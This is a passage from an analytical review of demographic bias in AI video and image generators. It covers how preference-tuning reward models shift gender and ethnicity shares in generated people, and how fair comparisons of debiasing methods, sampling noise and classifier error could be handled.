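where $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the frames and the first term is the ordinary loss for learning to make video. If the reward model scores men slightly higher, every frame of every training clip pushes the generator a little towards men.

### From people's choices to the finished videos

To measure the effect, the researchers built VideoBiasEval, a set of prompts about 42 activities such as baking, fishing and praying. The subject is "a person" in 42 prompts, and another 294 add one of seven ethnicities, as in "an East Asian person". No prompt states a gender. The researchers made ten videos per prompt, and three vision-language models labelled the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video. Each model's majority label across the frames became its label for the video, and the majority across the three models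 became the final label. In a check on 400 videos, the final label matched the human majority 99% of the time for gender but only 83% for ethnicity.

They also checked whether any skew came from HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, two large collections of human choices between images. When one image showed a man and the other a woman, annotators favoured men in 18 of the 26 activities that HPDv2 covered well enough. In Pick-a-Pic they favoured women in 11 of 18, which is close to what chance would give.

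The researchers next tested the reward models trained on such choices. They used the image generator FLUX to make pictures of men and women doing each activity, then had each reward model score the pictures against a prompt that didn't mention gender. The "lean" in the table is the difference between the average scores for men and women, in standard deviations. The last two columns show the published bias scores for the tuned video model, converted to percentages.

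| Reward used for tuning | Choices in its training data | Lean of the reward model | Men in the videos | White people in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | HPDv2, mostly towards men | 0.60 towards men | 96% | 87% |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic, slightly towards women | 0.12 towards women | 69% | 88% |
| HPSv2.1 | Not released | 0.10 towards women | 61% | 93% |

The gender share moved in the direction of the reward model's lean all three times, but the size of the lean poorly predicted the size of the shift. HPSv2.1 leaned only slightly towards women (0.10, against 0.07 for the CLIP model it was built from), yet tuning with it cut the share of men by 29 percentage points.

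HPSv2.1 may be rewarding a trait that correlates with gender. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and found that attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of both HPSv2.1 and PickScore. When they optimised 300 generated faces for HPSv2.1, 61 changed from men to women and only three from women to men. Many also became younger. The extra women in the tuned videos could therefore be a side effect of favouring young, conventionally pretty faces, which most people wouldn't call fairness.

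The other rewards used in tuning matter too. The tuning of T2V-Turbo-V1 combined HPSv2.1 with two models that compare whole clips with the text. Cai and colleagues measured 92% men in that model's output, compared with 88% for the untuned model it came from.

### A misleading improvement in ethnicity

The White share seems to have risen with HPSv2.1, although Cai and colleagues conclude that HPSv2.1 made White people less over-represented. They base this on their score for the gap between the White share and an equal share, which fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

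The paper defines an equal share as one-seventh, or 14%, because there are seven groups. But it also puts Middle Eastern people 43 percentage points below an equal share, which is impossible if an equal share is 14%. The published figures add up if an equal share is calculated only among the groups that appeared. Before tuning, four groups appeared, so an equal share was 25% and White people made up 64 + 25 = 89%. After tuning with HPSv2.1, the score improved because Black and East Asian people had disappeared from the videos. Only White and Middle Eastern people were left, so an equal share was 50% and White people made up 43 + 50 = 93%.

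It is also unclear whether the human choices favoured White people. The paper infers a strong preference from White people's share of the chosen images, which was 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. But if 43% of the images on offer showed White people, choosing at random would give the same result. HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, scored White people slightly below average in this study. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that an HPS model ranked White people highest, but they used faces and pictures of people at work instead of everyday activities.

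Most of the skew was there before any preference tuning. About 45% of the people doing these activities in WebVid-10M, a large set of training videos, were men, but two untuned video models showed 74% and 88% men. Cai and colleagues suspect that the skew came from the image models that developers built them on. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) also trace demographic bias mainly to the data used before preference tuning, and attribute narrow ideas of beauty to the tuning itself.

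### Stereotypes that hold still

A video model can also change a person's apparent gender or ethnicity partway through a clip. Cai and colleagues measure this with Temporal Attribute Stability, the share of frames whose label matches the video's majority label. If 14 of 16 frames show a man and two show a woman, the score is 0.875.

Under all three rewards, the people in the videos changed less from frame to frame. With HPSv2.0, the proportion of videos with the same gender label in every frame rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. With HPSv2.1, the proportion with a constant ethnicity label rose from 56.7% to 83.3%. This is probably because the reward is applied to individual frames. If blurred or ambiguous faces score badly, training pushes every frame towards the same kind of clear face.

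The researchers worry that this makes stereotypes harder to notice. Viewers can see that something went wrong when a face flickers between a man's and a woman's, but a man who stays a man for the whole clip looks like a deliberate choice. The concern is reasonable for HPSv2.0, which made the videos both steadier and more male. But stability isn't a bias in itself. HPSv2.1 also made gender steadier while adding many more women, and a correction that flickered would be useless. Part of the gain in ethnicity may also come from the labelling, since clear faces are easier to classify and fewer groups leave less room for confusion.

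### A reward built to favour women

Cai and colleagues then tried to use the effect on purpose:

1. They took the FLUX images, with 100 men and 100 women for each of the 42 activities and seven ethnicities.
2. They paired every man with every woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity, which gave 100 × 100 × 42 × 7 = 2.94 million pairs.
3. They marked the woman as the better image in every pair. The accompanying prompt mentioned the ethnicity and activity but not the gender.
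4. They added 537,660 pairs of images without faces from HPDv2 and fine-tuned CLIP on the whole set to make a reward model.
5. They tuned the video model with this reward for 200 steps.

The researchers wrote the preferences themselves, so the method did not depend on annotators preferring women. The resulting reward model favoured women by 0.74 standard deviations, about seven times as much as HPSv2.1. The share of men among the people shown fell from 90% to 65%, ranging from 55% among East Asian people to 70% among Black people. This is a large correction, but HPSv2.1 had unintentionally produced a larger one. A dataset in which the man was always the preferred choice raised the share of men to 98%, so the same technique can also make a skew worse.

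The experiment was not designed to change the ethnic mix. Both people in each pair had the same ethnicity, so the pairs did not train the reward model to prefer one ethnic group over another. The paper reports no ethnicity shares for the corrected model.

### Why the correction has no natural stopping point

A reward that always favours women has no target distribution, so it pushes the model to show more women whether they are 10% or 60% of the people shown. Onoda and colleagues showed this with a toy model that chose among nine categories. Rewarding one category concentrated the output on it, whereas rewarding a set of samples for covering all nine spread the output across them and raised the rarest category from 1% to 11%. The 65% in the video experiment therefore probably reflects when training stopped and how strongly the ordinary loss limited the change.

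A uniform shift towards women also affects activities that don't need it. Going from 10% to 35% women multiplies the odds of seeing a woman by almost five. If the tuning multiplied the odds this much for every activity, one that started with equal numbers of women and men would end up with 83% women. The paper's examples of activities that shifted towards women are baking, sleeping and sweeping. Baking and sweeping are housework, so some of the improvement in the average may have come from putting more women in stereotypical roles.

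Cai and colleagues chose a one-sided reward because they expected a neutral one to reinforce the existing imbalance. They didn't test this, and a reward that truly didn't depend on gender would not directly push the gender mix either way.

Researchers working on images have used a third option, a reward that depends on the whole batch. The reward in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) was highest when four skin-tone categories appeared equally often in the output of Stable Diffusion 2. Chen and colleagues' reward in *HoloFair* favours whichever group is scarce and falls to zero when the groups are equally common. Either reward would stop pushing a video model to change the mix of groups once the mix was even, although scoring a batch of videos takes more computation than scoring a batch of images.

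### Quality and the missing prompt test

Cai and colleagues report no quality or stability scores for the corrected video model, so the correction's effect on either is unknown. They suggest that a suitable mixture of preference data could reduce bias and preserve visual quality, but they didn't train a model on one. A company would want to use a quality reward alongside the corrective one, but if the quality reward were HPSv2.0, the two would shift the gender balance in opposite directions.

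They ran no prompt-level baseline either. An obvious one would be to add "man" or "woman" to each prompt at random. They had already used such prompts to make the FLUX images, and most annotators agreed that 97 of 100 sampled images showed the right attributes. If the untuned video model followed its prompts equally well, this baseline would have produced a nearly even split without training.

### Whether later prompts have to fight the reward

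Training can correct demographic bias in a video model, but ordinary training for quality can also introduce it. Users' prompts would then probably have to overcome that bias, though this is an inference. None of the prompts used to test the tuned video models stated a gender, so we can't tell from the study whether tuning made requests for women more likely to fail.

The closest evidence concerns attractiveness in still images. Mannering and colleagues gave PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the starting noise for the reward HPSv2.1, which is supposed to measure how well an image matches its prompt. The average attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt specified an unattractive face. The effect was smaller in SDXL-Turbo, where the average rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

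Guo and colleagues found a similar conflict in reward scores. When a prompt asked for a badly lit, noisy picture, the reward model HPSv3 gave 11.56 to a conventional picture and 0.17 to one that matched the prompt. A generator tuned on such scores would learn to ignore the request for bad lighting and noise.

Models may follow requests for a gender more reliably, as HiDream did in headshots despite its strong default towards young women. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving "a woman is fishing" to the same video model before and after tuning with HPSv2.0 and counting how many of the people in the videos are men.

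## Why the studies disagree, and how to compare the methods fairly

The studies disagree mainly because they compared different things. Built-in methods beat prompts that ask for fairness in general terms, but prompts that name a group usually came closer to the target than the built-in methods tested against them. Several of these comparisons were unfair because one method was given better information or ran on a model it wasn't designed for.

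### The results side by side

The table lists comparisons of the two approaches on the same generator. "Native" means the built-in method was designed for that generator or a close relative, and "moved" means researchers adapted it from a different kind of generator.

| Study | Backbone | Prompt method | Built-in method | Information | Target | Closer to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sentence asking for fairness | Fine-tuning, native | Only the training used a list of groups | Equal shares | Built-in |
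| Luo and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Names a group | Fine-tuning, native | Both used a list of groups | Real-world shares | Prompt, narrowly |
| Kang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | Names a random gender | Guided denoising, native | Only the built-in method used past images | Equal shares | Built-in |
| Fu and colleagues, vague prompt | Stable Diffusion 3 | "Please avoid gender bias." | FairImagen, native | Only FairImagen used a list of groups | Equal shares | Built-in |
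| Fu and colleagues, explicit prompt | Stable Diffusion 3 | Names groups in equal numbers | FairImagen, native | Both used a list of groups | Equal shares | Prompt, except for age |
| *IMPLICIT-Bench* | Qwen-Image | Rewriting | Embedding steering, native | Both knew the stereotype | Least stereotyping | Tie |
| Zhong and colleagues | Open-Sora | Names a random gender | FairT2V, native | Both used two genders | Equal shares | Prompt, with worse video quality |
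| Chen and colleagues | Wan2.2 | Names the gender that is short | Three image methods, moved | Only the prompt method used past videos | Equal shares | Prompt |

The built-in method came closer in three rows. In two of them the prompt it was compared with was a vague sentence, and in the third only the built-in method could react to earlier images. Prompts came closer in four rows, and in all four they named a group. The two rows from Fu and colleagues are the clearest evidence that the wording matters, because they share a generator, a set of occupations and a classifier, yet whether FairImagen came closer depended on which prompt it was compared with.

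The built-in methods varied as much as the prompts did. FairImagen worked far better on the model it was built for than on Wan2.2, and we can't tell from a single score whether the idea or the adaptation failed. The label "moved" also needs checking, because Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön describe all of their comparison methods as designed for the older type of denoiser, but FairImagen was built for Stable Diffusion 3, which already uses a transformer.

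Researchers may also have influenced the results by testing their own methods. Shen, Kang and Chen each ranked their own method first, while the two benchmark papers, whose researchers had less reason to favour any one method, found the smallest differences. But Fu and Zhong each published results in which explicit prompts beat their own method on balance.

Some apparent agreement between papers comes from reusing the same results. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* and *Debias Anything* report identical scores for Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning because both took them from earlier work, so the scores count as one measurement.

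### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of the two approaches would follow these rules:

1. Use the same backbone for every method, then repeat the test on a second one. Before any correction, men and women were far closer to parity in Seedance 2.0 than in Kling v2.6, so the same method faces a different task on each.
2. Use the same prompts, in several wordings. *Debias Anything* cites measurements in which the share of women among Stable Diffusion 1.4's doctors ranged from 4% to 58% across four prompt templates. A method tested on only one template could look nearly perfect or nearly useless.
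3. Aim every method at the same target. Otherwise the scores favour whichever method was built for that target, as may have happened in Luo and colleagues' comparison.
4. Give every method the same information: the list of groups, the stereotype that the prompt evokes, and the record of past outputs. Otherwise the test measures the value of the information.
5. Use the strongest version of each approach. For prompts, that means naming an attribute in natural wording, checking first whether the context settles it, and using a quota or feedback. For built-in methods, it means one designed for the backbone, or one that has first reproduced its published result on its original model.
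6. Spend equal effort on tuning. Fu and colleagues tuned every method on the same 20 occupations, which is good practice. Prompts need this too, since "a female nurse" and "a nurse, female person" may give different results.
7. Test on prompts that nobody used for tuning, including some that are already balanced and some whose context settles the answer, such as "the King of France". A test made up only of skewed prompts can't detect a method that damages balanced ones.
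8. Publish signed results for each prompt, such as 30 points too many women, so that readers can see an overcorrection.
9. Measure how well the output matches the user's original words, not the rewritten ones. Report image quality, refusals and outputs that nobody could classify alongside it.
10. Count the total cost, including training, extra computation for each output, discarded images and human labelling.

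Which method uses the least computing can depend on how many images people generate. Shen and colleagues' training took 384 processor-hours for each version. If a language model added one second of comparable processor time to every prompt, the training would use less processor time overall after about 1.4 million images, assuming the company never changes its target. Steering each person separately slows down the generation of every image.

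### Eight videos per occupation

Chen and colleagues made eight videos for each occupation, and their bias score is the average distance of the gender split from half. Even an exactly fair generator would not score zero on this. If each video independently has a 50% chance of showing a woman, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{8}|k-4|\binom{8}{k}\frac{1}{2^8} \approx 0.137.$$

Mem2Fair scored 0.052. Over 50 occupations, a fair generator's average score would have a standard deviation of about 0.016 between tests, so 0.052 is more than five standard deviations below the score expected from independent sampling. Mem2Fair scored this low because it requested whichever gender had appeared less often. A simpler version that counted its own requests, without checking the videos, scored 0.112, which is also below the expected score for a fair coin.

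If a built-in method had perfectly retrained Wan2.2, so that every neutral prompt was equally likely to give a man or a woman, the model would therefore still have scored about 0.137 and looked more than twice as biased as Mem2Fair. The three methods in the actual comparison did much worse than that, scoring from 0.367 to 0.500.

The same problem affects every study that makes a small number of outputs per prompt, but it shrinks as the number grows:

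| Outputs per prompt | Used by | Average distance from half for a fair generator |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Chen and colleagues | 13.7 points |
| 12 | Fu and colleagues | 11.3 points |
| 60 | Shen and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues | 5.1 points |
| 250 | Friedrich and colleagues | 2.5 points |

When outputs are independent, researchers can remove this effect by using squared distances and subtracting the part that chance would produce:

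$$(\hat p - q)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of women, $q$ the target and $n$ the number of outputs. With six women in eight videos and a target of half, this gives 0.0625 − 0.0268 = 0.036. With five women it gives −0.018. A negative squared distance makes no sense for one occupation, but for a fair generator these values average out to zero over many occupations.

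Comparing two methods on a single occupation can take hundreds of outputs. A researcher needs about 390 from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 60% women at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 50% from 70% takes just over 90 from each. Averaging over many occupations reduces the number needed for each occupation, but the result then describes the average rather than any one occupation, such as nursing.

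### Balance over a sequence, or a fair chance each time

Whether Mem2Fair's low score is a real advantage depends on who sees the videos. For a newspaper that prints 50 pictures of doctors, the balance within those 50 matters. If the gender in each picture were drawn independently at even odds, one gender would appear in 19 or fewer about 12% of the time. A quota or a running count prevents that. The same applies to a textbook, a stock-photo library or a page of search results.

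For someone who asks for a single picture of a nurse, only the underlying probability matters. A running count may not even balance what each user of a shared service sees. If software strictly alternates between women and men, and two people take turns asking for a nurse, one gets only women and the other only men, although the company's overall record is balanced. Mem2Fair is less rigid, but it also keeps its record by occupation rather than by user.

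Researchers can measure the balance over a sequence by running the system as intended. To find the underlying probability, they can clear the record, keep only the first video, and repeat this a few hundred times. For systems that write an attribute into the prompt, it's also worth measuring the compliance rate for each attribute separately.

### A perfect total with no male nurses

Suppose a generator makes 100 images of nurses and 100 of engineers:

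| Occupation | Women | Men | Distance from half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 100 | 0 | 50 points |
| Engineers | 0 | 100 | 50 points |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0 points |

Suppose a generator produces images of 100 engineers, all men, and 100 nurses, all women. A parity score calculated from the total would be perfect, although each occupation is as unbalanced as possible. The total also depends on what people request. With 300 engineers instead of 100, the share of women falls to 25%, although the generator hasn't changed.

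Pooling can hide an imbalance but can't create one. If $p_i$ is the mix for prompt $i$, with the same number of images for each of $m$ prompts, then

$$\Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i - q \Bigr\rVert \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lVert p_i - q \rVert .$$

*KG-FairDiff* includes a version of this result for equal shares. The left side measures the imbalance in the total, and the right side measures the average imbalance within prompts. Unmodified Seedance 2.0 is a milder example than the invented one. Its total was about 21 percentage points from an even split, but individual occupations were 30 points away on average. Some of that gap is sampling noise, because each occupation had only eight videos.

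The total has the advantage of being much less noisy. A fair generator's total over 400 videos would be only about 2 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 13.7 for each set of eight. A good study reports both figures, and also reports combinations of attributes. If all the women are Black and all the men are White, gender and race can each be split evenly even though no White women or Black men appear.

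### Correcting for classifier error

Most studies let a classifier count the men and women, and even an accurate classifier can distort the result. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, hand-labelled thousands of generated faces to see by how much. Let $p$ be the true share of women, $a_w$ the chance that the classifier labels a woman correctly and $a_m$ the same for a man. The share it reports is, on average,

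$$\hat p = p\,a_w + (1-p)(1-a_m).$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{\hat p - (1-a_m)}{a_w + a_m - 1}.$$

One of their tests used StyleGAN2, an older generator of faces, and a classifier that recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men. By hand count, 64.2% of the faces were women, but the classifier reported about 61.0%. The correction gives

$$\frac{0.610 - 0.017}{0.947 + 0.983 - 1} \approx 0.638,$$

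which is much closer. The uncorrected figure was off by 5% of the true value. An earlier debiasing paper, using the same classifier, had reported an improvement of 2.35%, and two others had reported improvements of less than 1% over that one. Errors of this size could swamp such gains, but they can't explain a change as large as Mem2Fair's.

Classifier error can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 85% of women and 95% of men. If method A produces exactly 50% women, the classifier labels 45% of its images as women. If method B produces 55% women, the classifier labels 49% as women. Method B then appears closer to parity, although method A is exactly at parity. The correction recovers both true shares but makes the margins of error 25% wider, because it divides by 0.8. With several racial groups, the two accuracy rates become a table of how often the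 classifier labels each group as each other group, and the correction inverts that table. The correction becomes unreliable when the classifier can barely tell two groups apart.

The correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same for every method. Teo and colleagues measured these rates on real photographs and found that they carried over well to their generated faces. But debiasing can change the faces, and with them the error rates. Shen and colleagues found that training exploited their gender classifier, and other methods may produce faces that look neither clearly male nor clearly female. The safest approach is to label a sample of images from each method by hand.

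The attractiveness classifier in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) was wrong for 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones. Those errors could explain the gap of 13.9 percentage points between angry and neutral faces only if the classifier made different mistakes on angry faces than on neutral ones. Researchers comparing debiasing methods should likewise check whether the classifier makes different mistakes on each method's images.

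Published error rates may also be out of date. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that companies updated their face-analysis software after the *Gender Shades* audit and substantially reduced its extra errors on darker-skinned women.

### When the judge is a vision-language model

Newer studies often replace the classifier with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture. These models usually recognise gender when it is clearly visible, but they have strong defaults when it isn't. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four open models on more than 800 pictures of workers with no visible face or other sign of gender. When the models had to guess, they labelled hairdressers male in 88–97% of cases and nurses male in 33–58%. The error therefore depends on the occupation,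 and a single correction for the whole test wouldn't remove it.

Such a default could make a useless method look effective. Suppose a generator draws 100 hairdressers, all women, and a supposed debiasing method only blurs or hides 20 of the faces. A judge that labels 90% of unclear hairdressers male would count 18 men, so the measured share of women would fall from 100% to 82% even though every hairdresser is still a woman.

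Letting the judge answer "can't tell" would avoid most of this. Three of the four models almost never assigned a gender when Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked only what the person was doing. Colours may still influence a judge, since changing the clothes from blue to pink substantially weakened the model's internal association with men.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, because two judges with the same weakness would agree and both be wrong. In Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, different families of diffusion vision-language models had gender biases in opposite directions, and accuracy was close to zero for some under-represented racial groups. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 gave the same label to 77% of images, and nearly all the disagreement was about whether an image showed either attribute clearly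 enough to count.

Answers of "can't tell", undetected faces and refused requests leave gaps in the data. If 100 requests produce 40 women, 40 men and 20 unusable results, the measured split is even, but the true share of women could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Reporting that range is more honest than dropping the 20 unusable results. These gaps matter little for Chen and colleagues, whose software found a usable face in at least 390 of every 400 videos, but a lot for a service that refuses a fifth of all requests.

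### What the labels can't capture

A generated person has no actual gender identity or ancestry, so even a perfect correction for classifier error recovers only the labels human viewers would have given. Human viewers also disagree with each other, especially about race, and most of these studies allow only two genders.

The target for equal representation depends on how many racial groups a study uses. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used four, Fu and colleagues five, Chen and colleagues six, and *KG-FairDiff* seven. An equal share for White people is 25% with four groups and 14% with seven, so a generator could meet the first target exactly and miss the second by 11 points. The four-group version also has no category for Latino or Middle Eastern people, so the classifier has to put them in another group.

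Official statistics are also an imperfect match for images, because surveys usually ask people to describe themselves, while a classifier judges by appearance. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared images with population data for places, occupations and surnames. They measured skin tone separately from race, which is useful because a generator can show people of different apparent races who are all fairly light-skinned. Imagen 4 Fast over-represented White people more than two other models did, and the people it generated had lighter and more uniform skin tones. However, measured skin tone can change with the lighting.

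Some attributes are hard to show in a picture. *IMPLICIT-Bench* tested which of its contrasts the generator could draw and the judges could recognise. Scenes about socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality failed this test. The requests for the stereotype and for its opposite both succeeded in at most 12% of cases, and the judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral images. A low stereotype score for these attributes may therefore mean only that they weren't visible in the images.

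Scoring by appearance can also reward exaggeration. If a disabled person counts only when the judge can see a disability, a method scores best by showing every disabled person in a wheelchair, as Sora did. Human reviewers should therefore check how a method depicts each group as well as how often.

### The closest studies so far

None of the 2026 comparisons follows all of these rules. The multi-person study by Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön probably comes closest. They tested every method on two backbones and on occupations they had not used to calculate their own steering directions, and they reported margins of error, prompt alignment, image quality and running time. The human raters agreed well about which group looked more diverse (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less about which picture matched the prompt better (about 0.43).

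Its main gap is the lack of a prompt baseline, so it compares built-in methods only with each other. It also tests mostly skewed occupations, so it is unlikely to detect when a method skews a balanced one.

Chen and colleagues tested the strong prompt method that this study lacks, along with unseen occupations and a second target. But their built-in methods were at a disadvantage, and their fairness scores have no margins of error. *IMPLICIT-Bench* is the best of the three at giving both kinds of method equal information, but it used scenes selected for being skewed, and its rewriter was weak.

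Adding prompts to the multi-person test would take little work, because the occupations, the classifier and the results for the other methods already exist. Generating another 4,500 images with each person described in the prompt would take about ten hours on one graphics card, at the speed that Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön report for FLUX.1-dev.
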